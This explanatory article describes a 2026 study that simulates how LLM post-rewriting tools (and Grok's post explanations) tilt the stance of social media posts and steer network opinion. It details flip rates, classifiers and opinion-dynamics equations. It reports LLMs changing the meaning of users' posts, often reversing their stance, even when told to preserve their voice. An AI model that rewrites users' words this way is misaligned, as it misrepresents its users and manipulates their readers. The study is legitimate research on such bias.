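# Simulated opinion drift from AI-rewritten posts in the 2026 Oxford Internet Institute study

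## What did the Oxford and Potsdam researchers simulate?

Some social media platforms have offered a button that uses artificial intelligence to rewrite a user's draft post. LinkedIn called its version "Improve my post". A user who mildly favours a cause might click the button and publish a smoother version that favours it slightly more. One such change hardly matters, but the same AI system edits posts for many people on the network. If it shifts most of their posts in the same direction, they will appear to readers to support the cause more strongly than they did when they wrote their drafts.

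In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) simulated how such editing could affect opinion across a network. The simulated users' average opinion drifted in the direction of the AI system's bias. In some settings it drifted further than a single round of edits would have moved it, because users who had read biased posts then wrote posts of their own.

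The five authors are Stratis Tsirtsis, Kaivalya Rawal, Chris Russell, Brent Mittelstadt and Sandra Wachter. The work comes from the Oxford Internet Institute, a University of Oxford department that studies the social side of the internet, and the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, Germany. Wachter, the senior author, is a professor of technology and regulation, which may be why the paper, though heavy on matrix algebra, also has a section on European law.

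### Posts, scores and networks

The AI systems are large language models (LLMs), programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict which word is likely to come next. Given an instruction and a draft, an LLM produces a new text piece by piece. An ordinary rewrite has no separate step that checks whether the new text keeps the draft's stance, so if the LLM is more likely to produce wording that leans one way, the rewrite can shift in that direction without anyone intending it. Jaques (2026) reports in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that over a billion people use LLMs, most often for help with writing, and that LLMs changed the meaning of essays significantly even when instructed to correct only the grammar.

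The researchers represented opinions as numbers from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). In one of their examples, the writer of a post about feminism remarks, with some sarcasm, that wanting a better world for everyone "makes me ugly". The post scored 0.704. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small LLM from Meta, rewrote it as a post by someone "proud to stand up for a world where everyone can thrive", which scored 0.965. The difference, 0.261, is the directional bias of that rewrite. The new version takes the same side more emphatically, and followers would read it instead of the original.

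Representing an opinion as a single number loses a lot of information. Someone who is torn about abortion and someone who has never thought about it might both score 0.5. Averages lose even more. If six users are at 0.25 and four are at 0.75, the average is 0.45, though none of the ten is near the middle. The study's main results concern averages, so they are easy to misread. A rise from 0.45 to 0.55 could mean that everyone moved slightly, or that two people in ten changed sides and the rest didn't move.

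The simulation also needs a graph, or map, of who reads whom, with a node for each user and an edge for each connection. On Twitter the edges have a direction, since one account can follow another that does not follow it back, while a Facebook friendship runs both ways. The graph determines which users a tilted post reaches and how far the tilt can spread through what those users write next. Tsirtsis and colleagues took their graphs from real connections on Twitter, Facebook and Google Plus, but drew the users' starting opinions at random.

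Researchers have long used models of opinion dynamics to describe how people update their beliefs through contact with their peers, and when groups converge or keep disagreeing, as ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *How predictions drive consensus* (2026) explains. A simulation repeatedly applies a rule for updating opinions. Each simulated user starts with an opinion, sees what the neighbours have posted, moves partway towards it, and posts again. Tsirtsis and colleagues ran this process with and without AI editing. The drift is the difference between the average opinions at the end.

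The method is useful because researchers can easily run the simulation a second time with nobody using the AI button. A real platform offers no such comparison, so an observer who saw opinion shift there would struggle to identify the cause. Researchers can also easily change one condition at a time to see which ones increase the drift. A simulation can show, for instance, that small tilts may build up under a given rule of social influence, and that the average opinion then settles.

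Simulation cannot show whether people follow that rule. In this study, no people read rewritten posts and reported whether their opinions changed. The rounds of the simulation do not correspond to days or months, so the results don't show how long the drift would take. Tsirtsis and colleagues report a drift of up to 9.2 times the shift from one round of editing, but both quantities describe the simulated population. They list a large-scale study with human users as future work.

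### From the May version to the November version

Tsirtsis and colleagues posted the paper on 15 May 2026 on arXiv, a public server for research manuscripts. Two workshops at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in Seoul then accepted it: AI4Good and one on technical AI governance. The conference website lists *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* twice, with different abstracts. One ends with a test of Grok, the LLM built into the platform X. In the other, the authors leave out Grok and report that simple changes to an LLM's instructions are enough to control the bias.

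In a press release of 6 July, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026) announced that LLMs had consistently changed the direction of posts on contested topics, even when instructed to preserve the meaning. News sites covered the announcement immediately. On 21 July, after the Seoul presentation, the University of Oxford published a second announcement, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, which opened with the gap in the law.

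All of this rested on the May version, in which the researchers tested four LLMs: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Ministral-3-8B-Instruct, Qwen3-8B and gemma-3-12b-it. These are small models, with 8 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and they are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. That is a narrow basis for a headline like ThePrint's *AI favors gun control, legalisation of marijuana, and feminism, finds Oxford study* (2026). Some of the coverage also confused the posts, which the researchers had measured, with public opinion, which they had simulated. The headline of Mehrotra (2026), *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions*, is about the reader's opinions, which the study did not measure. The Next Web's *AI writing tools can subtly steer public opinion, Oxford study finds* (2026) does mention the simulation, but its next sentence uses the present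 tense to describe small biases dragging community opinion along, as if someone had observed this.

The revised version of 11 November covers nine models from five families. The additions include larger Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, the biggest with 70 billion parameters, and two models from OpenAI. OpenAI sells access to one of these, gpt-5.6-luna, but keeps its weights private. The authors also added a count of opinion flips, which are rewrites that landed on the opposite side of the issue from the original post, and a variant of the simulation in which users' stubbornness and use of AI change over time. By then LinkedIn had dropped the rewriting feature that inspired the paper, according to a footnote.

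The extra models broaden the evidence that LLMs tilt posts, but the simulations in both versions use rewrites from only one model, Google's gemma-3-12b-it. Neither version estimates how far opinion would drift if gpt-5.6-luna rewrote the posts.

### The Grok audit and the argument about EU law

Tsirtsis and colleagues also studied how an LLM explains posts rather than rewriting them. X has a feature called "Explain this post", in which Grok adds context to a post. The researchers rebuilt the feature from instructions that X has made public and ran it on 78 posts about abortion, 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life, with no more than one post per account. Grok returned three one-sentence claims per post in each of five runs, for a total of 1,170 claims. A second LLM, gpt-5.4, classified each claim as in favour of abortion, against it or neutral.

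When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, a majority of the claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The authors define the support bias as the probability that a claim backs a pro-life post minus the probability that a claim backs a pro-choice post, and estimate it at 0.24, with a 95% credible interval from 0.09 to 0.38. The opposition bias, a similar measure for contradiction, was 0.04, which is small but also distinguishable from zero.

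To find the cause of the biases, the researchers then left out, one at a time, the four guidelines in X's instructions on what makes a good response. Only one guideline significantly raised both biases: "Provide truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary, but remain objective." Including it added about 0.20 to the support bias, and without it neither bias was statistically significant.

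This second step is more convincing than the 0.24 alone, because most of the gap disappeared when the researchers removed the guideline and kept the posts the same. Without that step, the gap might have reflected differences between the 39 posts on each side, if the pro-life ones happened to make claims that were easier to back up. The test covers one topic and is still a reconstruction, because the researchers accessed Grok through its developer's programming interface rather than the button on X.

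The researchers used only gemma-3-12b-it's rewrites in the network simulations, not the Grok result. On abortion, gemma's rewrites tilt towards the "in favour" side, the opposite direction to the Grok result. The study therefore does not estimate how Grok's explanations might affect opinion on X. The audit supports a separate claim that a platform can set the direction of a bias with one sentence of instructions, intentionally or not.

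The authors argue that this would mostly be legal in the European Union, based on two laws. The first, the AI Act, regulates AI systems and the companies behind them. Developers of general-purpose models must document how they test them, but it is unclear whether they have to test for a tilt in rewritten posts. Developers of the largest models must also assess and reduce "systemic risks". The authors read this category as covering things like illegal, false or discriminatory content, which would not include a post made slightly more enthusiastic about nuclear energy. Stricter rules apply to systems whose intended purpose is to influence votes, but a button for polishing posts does not have that purpose. Readers would probably not have to be told that an LLM had worked on a post, because the labelling duty for text applies only to text published to inform the public on matters of public interest.

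The authors wrongly describe the AI Act as not yet in force. It entered into force in August 2024, and the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. The error does not affect their main point, which is about what the Act covers. In their closing discussion, they call existing rules "powerless" against such risks, which is hard to reconcile with their article-by-article analysis, where they mostly conclude "unclear" or "unlikely".

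The second law, the Digital Services Act, looks like the better fit. It requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to investigate and mitigate systemic risks, which explicitly include negative effects on civic discourse and elections. The researchers believe that biased rewriting could have such effects. They don't say that the law applies, because nobody has yet shown that biased rewrites cause people to change their opinions or votes, and a simulation that assumes people move towards what they read cannot show this. A regulator might not have to wait for proof, though, since the Act's wording covers foreseeable effects as well as actual ones.

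## How did they measure what an AI rewrite does to a post's stance?

The simulated drift is based on an earlier measurement made without a network. Tsirtsis and colleagues took texts whose stance people had already judged, had LLMs rewrite them, and scored both versions with the same classifiers.

### The texts and the instructions

Their tweets come from SemEval-2016 Task 6, a public competition in stance detection, the task of getting a program to work out whether a text supports or opposes something. *Friends and Enemies of Clinton and Trump* (2017) describes how the organisers had crowdworkers label nearly 5,000 English tweets on six targets: atheism, climate change as a real concern, feminism, Hillary Clinton, the legalisation of abortion, and Donald Trump. The labels record what a reader infers. Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko point out in *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (2016) that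 a tweet praising one of Clinton's opponents can count as a tweet against her, and that a tweet need not mention its target at all. One tweet labelled as against atheism just lists commandments from Exodus.

The other source is the UKP Sentential Argument Mining Corpus, which Christian Stab and colleagues introduced in *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018). It contains single sentences from news reports, editorials, blogs, debate forums and encyclopedia articles. *TACAM* (2019) describes an argument in this corpus as any sentence that someone could use to support or oppose the topic. *Explainable Topic-Enhanced Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources* (2023) reports 25,492 sentences, of which 4,944 support their topic, 6,195 oppose it and 14,353 do neither. The eight topics are abortion, cloning, the death penalty, gun control,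 marijuana legalisation, the minimum wage, nuclear energy and school uniforms. Since abortion is in both collections, the study covers 13 topics. Tsirtsis and colleagues used only the texts that take a side, which excluded more than half of the UKP sentences.

The researchers used the UKP sentences to simulate users who have an argument and want help drafting a post, and the tweets to simulate users who have written a post and want it improved. The main results concern the second task, which is closer to what LinkedIn's button did. For each topic, the researchers sampled up to 200 tweets per side, keeping only those that their classifiers had placed on the correct side.

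The researchers gave each LLM a standing instruction to make posts clear and concise, in two or three sentences, "while keeping the user's voice and meaning". In separate requests, they then asked it to improve each tweet, make it more engaging, or write a more polished version. Because LLM output varies from run to run, they collected five rewrites for each request, or 15 per tweet. The 400 tweets on feminism therefore produced about 6,000 rewrites from each model.

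The instruction to make a tweet "more engaging" arguably invites stronger wording, so an LLM that turns a mild endorsement into a rousing one has partly done what the user asked. That wouldn't explain why the wording would get stronger on one side than on the other, though. A bigger worry is that the requests to improve a tweet didn't tell the LLM the topic or the writer's side. It had to work out both from a single, possibly sarcastic tweet from about 2016, without the surrounding thread. People would get some of these wrong too. A LinkedIn draft is probably easier to interpret, so the error rates on these tweets may be higher than a real rewriting button would produce.

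Some of the tweets are hateful, and the LLMs sometimes refused to edit them. The researchers used Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to detect these refusals and excluded them from the results. Eight of the nine models refused fewer than 2% of the requests to improve a tweet. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b refused 8.9%, so its results are based on a slightly less hateful set of posts than those of the other models.

### From a text to an opinion score

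Tsirtsis and colleagues scored stance using embedding models, which convert each text into a list of numbers (about 4,000 in this case) called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They instructed each model to focus on whether the text supports or opposes the topic. For each topic, they averaged the embeddings of the human texts labelled "in favour" and, separately, those labelled "against". A new text gets a high score if its embedding is closer to the "in favour" average than to the "against" average.

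To be exact, let s₊ be the cosine similarity between the text's embedding and the "in favour" average, and s₋ its similarity to the "against" average. (Cosine similarity measures how nearly two lists of numbers point in the same direction.) The classifier's confidence that the text is in favour is

c = exp(s₊/τ) / [exp(s₊/τ) + exp(s₋/τ)]

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the confidence reacts to a difference in similarity. If the two similarities are equal, c is 0.5. The researchers built five such classifiers per topic from five different embedding models, and the opinion score is a weighted average of the five confidences:

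x = (a₁c₁ + … + a₅c₅) / (a₁ + … + a₅)

Each weight a is the classifier's accuracy on 40 held-out texts, 20 from each side. τ is the value that makes the confidences best fit the human labels on those same texts.

The ensemble of five classifiers matches the human-labeled stance for 86.6% of the tweets and 90.1% of the UKP sentences. The best single classifier for the tweets reaches 86.2%, and a different one, the best for the UKP sentences, reaches 90.1%. The researchers used five so that the results wouldn't depend on the quirks of one embedding model, which seems sensible even if it adds little accuracy.

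The classifiers' accuracy varies by topic. It is 93.4% for cloning but only 81.6% for feminism, so the study's most striking results, which concern feminism, rest on its least accurate classifications. The 92.0% figure for climate change somewhat overstates how well the classifiers perform. The macro F1 score, which gives both sides equal weight, is only 0.80 there, which typically happens when one side is rare and the classifiers do worse on it.

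All these figures are for texts written by people. To test whether a change of format makes the classifiers less accurate, the researchers used the averages from the UKP sentences on abortion to classify tweets about abortion, and the other way round. Accuracy stayed about the same. But LLM text is a further change of format, with its own rhythm and emoji, and nobody has compared the ensemble's scores for the rewrites with human readers' judgements.

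### The average tilt

For a post with score x and a rewrite with score y, the directional bias is β = y − x. A plain average of β would treat 15 rewrites of one odd tweet as 15 independent pieces of evidence. The researchers therefore fitted a Bayesian mixed-effects model, a regression that allows for repeated measurements of the same thing. Written out, it is

β = μ + γ·(original stance) + u(text) + v(request) + noise

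Here u lets the typical shift vary by tweet, and v lets it vary across the three requests. γ captures any difference between posts that began in favour and posts that began against. The study reports the intercept μ as the LLM's bias on a topic. Tsirtsis and colleagues describe it as the average over all pairs, which requires coding the two stances symmetrically, say as −½ and +½.

They excluded from this calculation any pair in which the post scored below 0.5 and its rewrite above 0.5, or the reverse, because they thought a user would be unlikely to publish a post that contradicts what the user meant. So μ measures how far the LLM shifts a post when the rewrite stays on the same side of 0.5.

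For gemma-3-12b-it, the model whose rewrites are used in the simulations, μ is distinguishable from zero on every topic. It points towards "in favour" on five of the six tweet topics and towards "against" on atheism. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Ministral-3-8B-Instruct gave similar patterns in May. The drafting task also gave similar results. Wachter and colleagues summarised the tendency shared by both tasks as favouring gun control, marijuana legalisation and feminism, and pushing against atheism and the death penalty.

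To test whether LLMs simply write their own opinions into other people's posts, the researchers asked each model for a statement on each topic beginning with "I believe that" and scored it with the same ensemble. In the November version, the correlation between these stated opinions and the biases is .41, so the stated opinions account for roughly a sixth of the variation in bias (.41² ≈ 0.17). When the models are asked directly about atheism, their statements favor it, but their edits tilt posts against it, so a company that checked its LLM only by asking for its views would miss this bias.

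### Posts that changed sides

Dropping the opinion flips makes sense if the question is what careful users would publish, but it leaves out much of what the LLMs wrote. For gemma-3-12b-it on feminism, the November version reports flip rates of 60.8% from "against" to "in favour" and 0.4% the other way. There were 200 "against" tweets with 15 rewrites each, so the main analysis discarded about 1,800 of roughly 3,000 rewrites and estimated the shift in stance of anti-feminist posts from the rest.

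The table gives flip rates on the tweets for three other models. In each cell, the first figure is the percentage of rewrites that went from "against" to "in favour", and the second is the percentage that went from "in favour" to "against".

| Topic | Ministral-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 59.4 / 1.2 | 30.0 / 1.3 | 18.8 / 0.9 |
| Climate change | 50.1 / 3.5 | 21.5 / 3.3 | 14.9 / 0.6 |
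| Abortion | 16.7 / 3.9 | 6.9 / 3.2 | 5.6 / 0.9 |
| Hillary Clinton | 15.6 / 4.4 | 5.2 / 1.3 | 2.3 / 0.5 |
| Donald Trump | 12.4 / 9.4 | 5.0 / 4.1 | 3.6 / 2.7 |
| Atheism | 3.6 / 19.3 | 1.9 / 4.9 | 3.6 / 1.5 |

The differences between models are large. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna flips anti-feminist tweets less than a third as often as gemma-3-12b-it, and its few flips on atheism mostly go in the opposite direction to the other models'. Model size alone doesn't explain these differences. The flip rate for anti-feminist tweets falls from 51.7% with the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to 41.7% with the 70-billion-parameter one, but rises from 30.0% with Qwen3-8B to 35.7% with Qwen3-32B.

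In May, Tsirtsis and colleagues called Qwen3-8B "generally unbiased", except for a moderate tilt on feminism. The counts they added in November make that description hard to defend. Qwen3-8B reversed the stance of 30% of the anti-feminist tweets and more than a fifth of the climate-sceptical ones. On the drafting task, it turned 17% of arguments for the death penalty into posts against it, while only 1% went the other way. Both findings can be correct, because an LLM that mostly leaves a stance alone but sometimes reverses it will look unbiased once the reversals are excluded.

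The models' results were more similar on the death penalty. The Llama, Ministral, Qwen and OpenAI models turned between 11% and 23% of the posts in favour into posts against, and at most about 2% of the posts against into posts in favour.

Some flips must be classifier errors. Cloning gives a rough idea of how many, because flips there are rare and split almost evenly between the two directions (3.8% and 4.0% for gpt-5.6-luna). On feminism, the ensemble misclassifies 18.4% of human tweets, uncomfortably close to gpt-5.6-luna's flip rate of 18.8%. But errors could explain that rate only if almost all of them went in one direction, since only 0.9% of flips went the other way. Error looks even less plausible as an explanation for gemma's 60.8%.

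The examples in the appendix show that many flips are real. One tweet reads, in part, "ice cracking in the summer?? SO ALARMING", followed by a hashtag that calls climate change a hoax. Ministral's rewrite treated the mock alarm as sincere, described thinning Arctic ice and replaced the hashtag with #ClimateAction, which raised the score from 0.207 to 0.974. Qwen3-32B turned a sneer at the idea of "a 60+ woman as president" into praise for her experience (0.035 to 0.985). The score fell from 0.757 to 0.108 when gemma-3-12b-it turned a tweet saying that Jesus "wasn't real" into a respectful note on how his story continues to inspire.

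Sarcasm may partly explain why the flips are so lopsided. If people who mock a cause write sarcastically more often than its supporters do, an LLM that takes sarcasm literally will mostly flip posts in one direction, even if nobody trained a political preference into it.

### Stance, tone and clarity

Rewrites that stay on the same side are harder to interpret. The feminism tweet whose score rose from 0.704 to 0.965 already had the hashtag #feminist, and its author may have been as committed as anyone. The rise shows that the classifiers became more confident about which side the text belongs to. The human labels are only "in favour" or "against", so the data don't link 0.7 to a mild belief or 0.95 to a strong one.

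In one tweet that Qwen3-32B rewrote, the writer asks Hillary Clinton to stop emailing, adds "I love you, but I need my space", and ends with a hashtag about still voting for her. The classifier scored the original 0.718 and the rewrite, which includes "can't wait to vote", 0.984. Part of the increase comes from added enthusiasm, and part probably comes from the fact that a plain declaration of support is easier to classify than a joke about email.

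If polishing merely made every text easier to classify, the scores of in-favour posts would rise and those of against posts would fall. For example, they might go from 0.75 to 0.90 and from 0.25 to 0.10. The biases would then be +0.15 and −0.15, which cancel, so μ would be zero. Greater clarity would produce a directional bias only if it shifted one side's scores more than the other's.

A change in tone could shift a post's measured stance. Mohammad and colleagues had tweets labelled for sentiment as well as stance, because people can express the same stance in positive or negative language. They found that knowing a tweet's sentiment helps a program classify its stance but isn't enough on its own. LLMs asked to improve a post tend to make it more positive, which may move it closer to the average "in favour" tweet even if its author's position hasn't changed.

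The pattern of gemma's biases fits this suspicion. Its rewrites tilt in favour of both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which a habit of sounding upbeat would explain better than a political leaning. The exception, atheism, also fits, since several of the "against atheism" tweets in the appendix are devotional. The rewrite of one tweet about the cross added thanks for "the ultimate gift of freedom", and its score moved from 0.165 to 0.052. However, an upbeat habit doesn't obviously explain the results on gun control. It also may not be harmless, because a criticism of Trump rewritten to sound sunny may well read as support. It is unclear how much of the measured shift a human reader would notice as a change of position.

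Tsirtsis and colleagues ran two checks that address these doubts. They put a political viewpoint before gemma-3-12b-it's standing instruction, in seven versions ranging from "You strongly support conservative views" to "You strongly support liberal views", with no viewpoint in the middle version. As expected, the measured bias rose for Clinton and fell for Trump as the viewpoint became more liberal, and the tilt in favour of abortion weakened and eventually reversed as it became more conservative. These shifts would be hard to explain if the scores reflected only polish or a cheerful tone, because all seven versions had to polish the same tweets.

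The viewpoint test is good evidence that the scores respond to stance, but weaker evidence that zero is in the right place. If the ensemble scores all LLM prose a little too far towards "in favour", the seven results would stay in the same order even though the middle one was wrong.

In the other check, the researchers recalculated the biases with the flips included, and the results held. This addresses the concern that dropping flips had created the pattern, but not concerns about the classifiers, which score the flips too. The obvious way to check the classifiers is to show people the originals and rewrites, without saying which is which, and ask where the writer stands. The researchers list studies with human participants as future work. Existing experiments on people who write with AI used other posts and other models.

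### From pairs of scores to a curve

The simulation requires an estimate of the LLM's effect at every opinion score, including scores that no tweet in the sample has. Tsirtsis and colleagues therefore fitted a continuous curve to the (x, y) pairs for each topic. This curve, the AI transformation f, gives the opinion that readers see when a user with opinion x posts through the LLM. To fit it, they averaged the scores of each text's rewrites, so that each text contributed one point, and then applied Nadaraya-Watson regression, a smoothing method.

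The idea is to estimate f(x) by averaging the rewrites of posts whose original scores were close to x, with the closest posts counting most:

f(x) = Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h) · yᵢ / Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ)/h), where K(u) = exp(−u²/2)

Suppose there were only three posts, with original scores of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 and rewrites at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.90, and let h be 0.1. For f(0.4), the post at 0.4 gets a weight of 1, the one at 0.3 gets 0.61 and the one at 0.6 gets 0.14. The weighted average of the rewrites is about 0.51, so a user mildly against the cause would look neutral to readers.

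The bandwidth h sets how far the averaging reaches. A small h gives a jagged curve that follows individual posts too closely, and a large one flattens real bends. The researchers chose h by leaving out each post in turn, predicting its rewrite from the remaining posts, and taking the value with the smallest typical error. The method has the advantage of not forcing f to be a straight line or any other particular shape.

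The paper doesn't specify whether these curves include the flips. It says the "subsequent analysis" covers only rewrites that stayed on their original side, which suggests that the flips were left out. But the description of the fitting refers only to the data, and the caption under the curves describes the points as texts and their LLM counterparts, without mentioning an exclusion. The difference matters a great deal for some topics. If 60% of anti-feminist posts at 0.25 came back at 0.9 and the rest at 0.3, f(0.25) would be 0.66 with the flips included, and readers would see a supporter of feminism. Without the flips it would be 0.30, and readers would see an opponent who had softened slightly.

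Dropping the flips would also affect the curve's shape. None of the remaining rewrites moves a post across 0.5, so f may have to climb steeply around the middle, and that steepness affects how large the simulated drift becomes. Dropping a flip is also not quite the same as modelling a user who rejects it, because that user would presumably publish the original draft, with its original score.

The doubt about clarity is more serious for f than for μ, because sharpening both sides equally cancels out in μ but not in f. In the earlier example, six users at 0.25 and four at 0.75 have an average of 0.45. If the LLM only sharpens their views, moving them to 0.10 and 0.90, the average that readers see falls to 0.42, even though the directional bias is zero by the study's own measure. Part of what f passes on to the simulated readers could therefore be clearer prose, which the simulation treats as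 stronger opinion.

The middle of the curve has the weakest support. Since the researchers left out texts that take neither side, a tweet that scores near 0.5 usually comes from someone whom the human labellers placed on one side but whose wording left the classifiers unsure. In the simulation, a user at 0.5 is a moderate, but the value of f at that point is based mostly on rewrites of ambiguously worded tweets by partisans.

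## How does the model turn rewritten posts into changed opinions?

The curve f gives only the opinion that readers see. To model how readers respond, Tsirtsis and colleagues took a rule from mathematical sociology that predates social media and applied f to each person's opinion as it reaches someone else.

### Averaging other people's opinions

The rule's simplest predecessor dates from 1956, when the social psychologist John French wanted to measure social power, or how much each member of a group can influence the group's final opinion. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (Proskurnikov and Tempo, 2017) describes his procedure, in which everyone repeatedly replaces their opinion with the plain average of the opinions they can hear, including their own.

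One of the study's examples has three people. The middle person hears both of the others, who each hear only the middle person. Their opinions start at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, with the middle person at 0.4. After one step they are at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.65, and after many steps all three settle at about 0.49. The middle person has the most influence because that person's starting opinion makes up 3/7 of the final figure, while the other two make up 2/7 each.

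DeGroot (1974), a statistician, reached a more general version from a different problem. He wanted to know how a committee could agree on one estimate of an unknown quantity when its members began with different ones. In his model, members can trust some colleagues more than others, so the average is a weighted one:

x_i(t+1) = Σ_j W_ij·x_j(t)

Here x_i(t) is person i's opinion at step t, and W_ij is the weight person i gives to person j. Each person's weights sum to 1.

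This rule tends to produce complete agreement. The whole group converges on a single number if everyone keeps some weight on their own current opinion and at least one person's views can reach everybody else, even indirectly. That suits a committee that has to issue one forecast, but it is a poor description of public opinion on abortion, which people have discussed for decades without agreeing.

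### Holding on to a starting opinion

In *Social influence and opinions*, Friedkin and Johnsen (1990) changed the rule so that disagreement could last. They proposed that whatever formed a person's first opinion keeps acting on it afterwards. For example, a shopkeeper who opposes a higher minimum wage because of the wage bill still has to pay that bill after hearing what the neighbours think. In their equation, a person's opinion at each step therefore combines the weighted average of everyone's previous opinions with the opinion that the person's own circumstances would produce without any discussion.

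If the three people in French's example put 30% of the weight on their starting opinions at every step, they settle at about 0.34, 0.46 and 0.66 instead of meeting at 0.49. They are closer together than they began but still disagree. As the weight on starting opinions approaches zero, the result approaches DeGroot's. Friedkin later described the theory as a series of generalisations that began with French.

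Friedkin and Johnsen argued that one process could produce both conformity and lasting division in groups, which two camps of sociologists had treated as rival subjects. A lone dissenter facing a unanimous group will move towards its view. If the group is divided, the dissenter's final opinion depends on which members have the most influence, and there may be no common view to conform to.

In the 1990 paper, one number set the balance between social influence and starting opinions for the whole group. Tsirtsis and colleagues follow the 1999 version, in which each person has a separate number, as *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* (2016) describes. The notation varies between papers. Tsirtsis and colleagues use λ for stubbornness, but Proskurnikov and Tempo use it for susceptibility, the opposite, so a λ of 0.3 in their tutorial describes someone who keeps 70% of the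 weight on the starting opinion. *Intransigence or compromise* (2026) uses θ for stubbornness.

### The rule with AI editing

With the AI added, the update rule is

x_i(t+1) = λ_i·x_i(0) + (1−λ_i)·Σ_j W_ij·y_j(t), with y_j(t) = f(x_j(t))

The symbols mean the following:

- x_i(0) is user i's innate opinion, the one the user starts with, and x_i(t) is the opinion the same user holds at step t.
- λ_i is user i's stubbornness. It lies strictly between 0 and 1, so nobody ignores the neighbours completely and nobody fully abandons the innate opinion.
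- W_ij is the influence weight that user i gives to user j. It is zero if i doesn't read j.
- y_j(t) is the opinion that readers see in user j's post, after the AI transformation f.

If f leaves every opinion as it is, y_j equals x_j and the rule is the ordinary Friedkin-Johnsen model.

At each step, the model mixes a user's innate opinion with whatever the neighbours are posting now. The user's current opinion, x_i(t), doesn't appear on the right-hand side unless the network contains a link from the user to himself. Without that link, if all the neighbours returned to their original views, the user would follow at the next step, and his earlier changes of opinion would have no effect.

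Take a user with an innate opinion of 0.25 and a stubbornness of 0.3, who follows two people and gives them equal weight. One is at 0.25 and the other at 0.75. Without AI, the neighbours' average is 0.5, and the user moves to

0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.425

Now suppose both neighbours post through an AI with f(x) = 0.8x + 0.18. Their posts appear as 0.38 and 0.78, which average 0.58, and the user moves to

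0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7 × 0.58 = 0.481

The edits raised the average of what the user read by 0.08. This made the user's opinion 0.056 higher, which is only 70% of that increase because of the user's stubbornness.

The user's opinion ends up at about 0.471 if only the neighbour at 0.25 uses the AI. It ends up lower, at about 0.436, if only the neighbour at 0.75 does, because this AI adds less to a post that is already favourable.

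At the next step the user posts too. If the AI also edits that post, followers see about 0.565, instead of the 0.425 they would have seen without any AI. Most of the difference comes from the edit to this post, which alone would have raised 0.425 to 0.52. The other 0.045 comes from the user's earlier change of position after reading edited posts. The edits to the two original accounts' posts therefore affect what the user's followers read, even if those followers have never seen the original accounts.

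### The AI as an invisible neighbour

The AI transformations that the researchers estimated from real rewrites are curves, which are hard to analyse on paper. For the mathematical part of the study they used a straight line instead:

f(x) = m·x + (1−m)·ν

The neutral point ν is the opinion score that the AI leaves unchanged, and m, a number between 0 and 1, is the share of the original opinion that the edit keeps. In the example above, m is 0.8 and ν is 0.9, since 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. This AI moves every post a fifth of the way to 0.9. A post at 0.25 rises by 0.13, one at 0.75 rises by 0.03, and one at 1.0 falls by 0.02.

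"Neutral" is slightly misleading here, because ν can be anywhere on the scale. An AI with a neutral point of 0.9 strongly favours the cause, while one with a neutral point of 0.5 would tone down both sides.

The straight line also leaves out edits that might make opinions on both sides more extreme, because with m below 1 it always brings opinions closer together. Turning 0.25 into 0.10 and 0.75 into 0.90, for example, would need an m of 1.6. The simulations can include such edits because they use the fitted curves instead of the straight line.

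Putting the straight line into the update rule splits it into three parts:

x_i(t+1) = λ_i·x_i(0) + m·(1−λ_i)·Σ_j W_ij·x_j(t) + (1−m)·(1−λ_i)·ν

The new opinion is a weighted average of the user's innate opinion, what the neighbours really think, and the AI's neutral point. For the user in the example, the weights are 0.30, 0.56 and 0.14, so the new opinion is 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.56 × 0.5 + 0.14 × 0.9 = 0.481, as before.

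The third part has the same form as the influence of one more person, so Tsirtsis and colleagues describe the AI as an "invisible neighbor" with a fixed opinion ν. The effect on the user is the same as following three accounts that nobody edits. The two real accounts have 40% of the influence each, and the third, whose opinion is fixed at 0.9, has the remaining 20%. Everyone on the network follows this third account, and nothing they post changes its opinion. It reduces the influence of the real neighbours but not the weight on the user's innate opinion, so it has little effect on a very stubborn user.

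The field has long used this technique. Proskurnikov and Tempo note that innate opinions can be treated the same way, as "virtual" people who never change their minds, and *Opinion dynamics in social networks with stubborn agents* similarly treats them as stationary leaders. In this interpretation, each user has a private virtual neighbour fixed at the user's own starting opinion, and all users share another fixed at ν.

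The image of an invisible neighbour depends on two simplifications. The first is that everybody's posts go through the AI, which the researchers assume in the algebra but not in the simulations. If only some users adopt it, the neighbour influences people more if they follow many adopters, and not at all if they follow none. The second is that f is a straight line. If f is curved, the AI's pull varies from post to post in a way that no single fixed opinion can reproduce.

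Tsirtsis and colleagues contrast their approach with a model by Li and colleagues, in which conversational AI systems are separate members of the network with fixed opinions of their own. In the straight-line case, however, the AI in Tsirtsis and colleagues' model acts much like such a member. The remaining difference is that users don't have to consult the AI or choose to follow it, because its influence reaches them through posts by people they already follow.

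### Editing a post and explaining a post

The researchers intend f to cover two kinds of AI feature. When an LLM edits a post before publication, x_j is the opinion in the draft and y_j is the opinion in the published version. When an LLM explains a post to a reader, as Grok does on X, x_j is the opinion in the post and y_j is the opinion the explanation supports. In both cases, the reader's average uses y_j rather than x_j.

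The model uses the same symbol for edited posts and explanations, although readers see them in different ways. An edited post replaces the draft, which followers never see, but an explanation appears next to the original, and the reader may take both into account. One could allow for this by choosing an f that lies between the post and the explanation.

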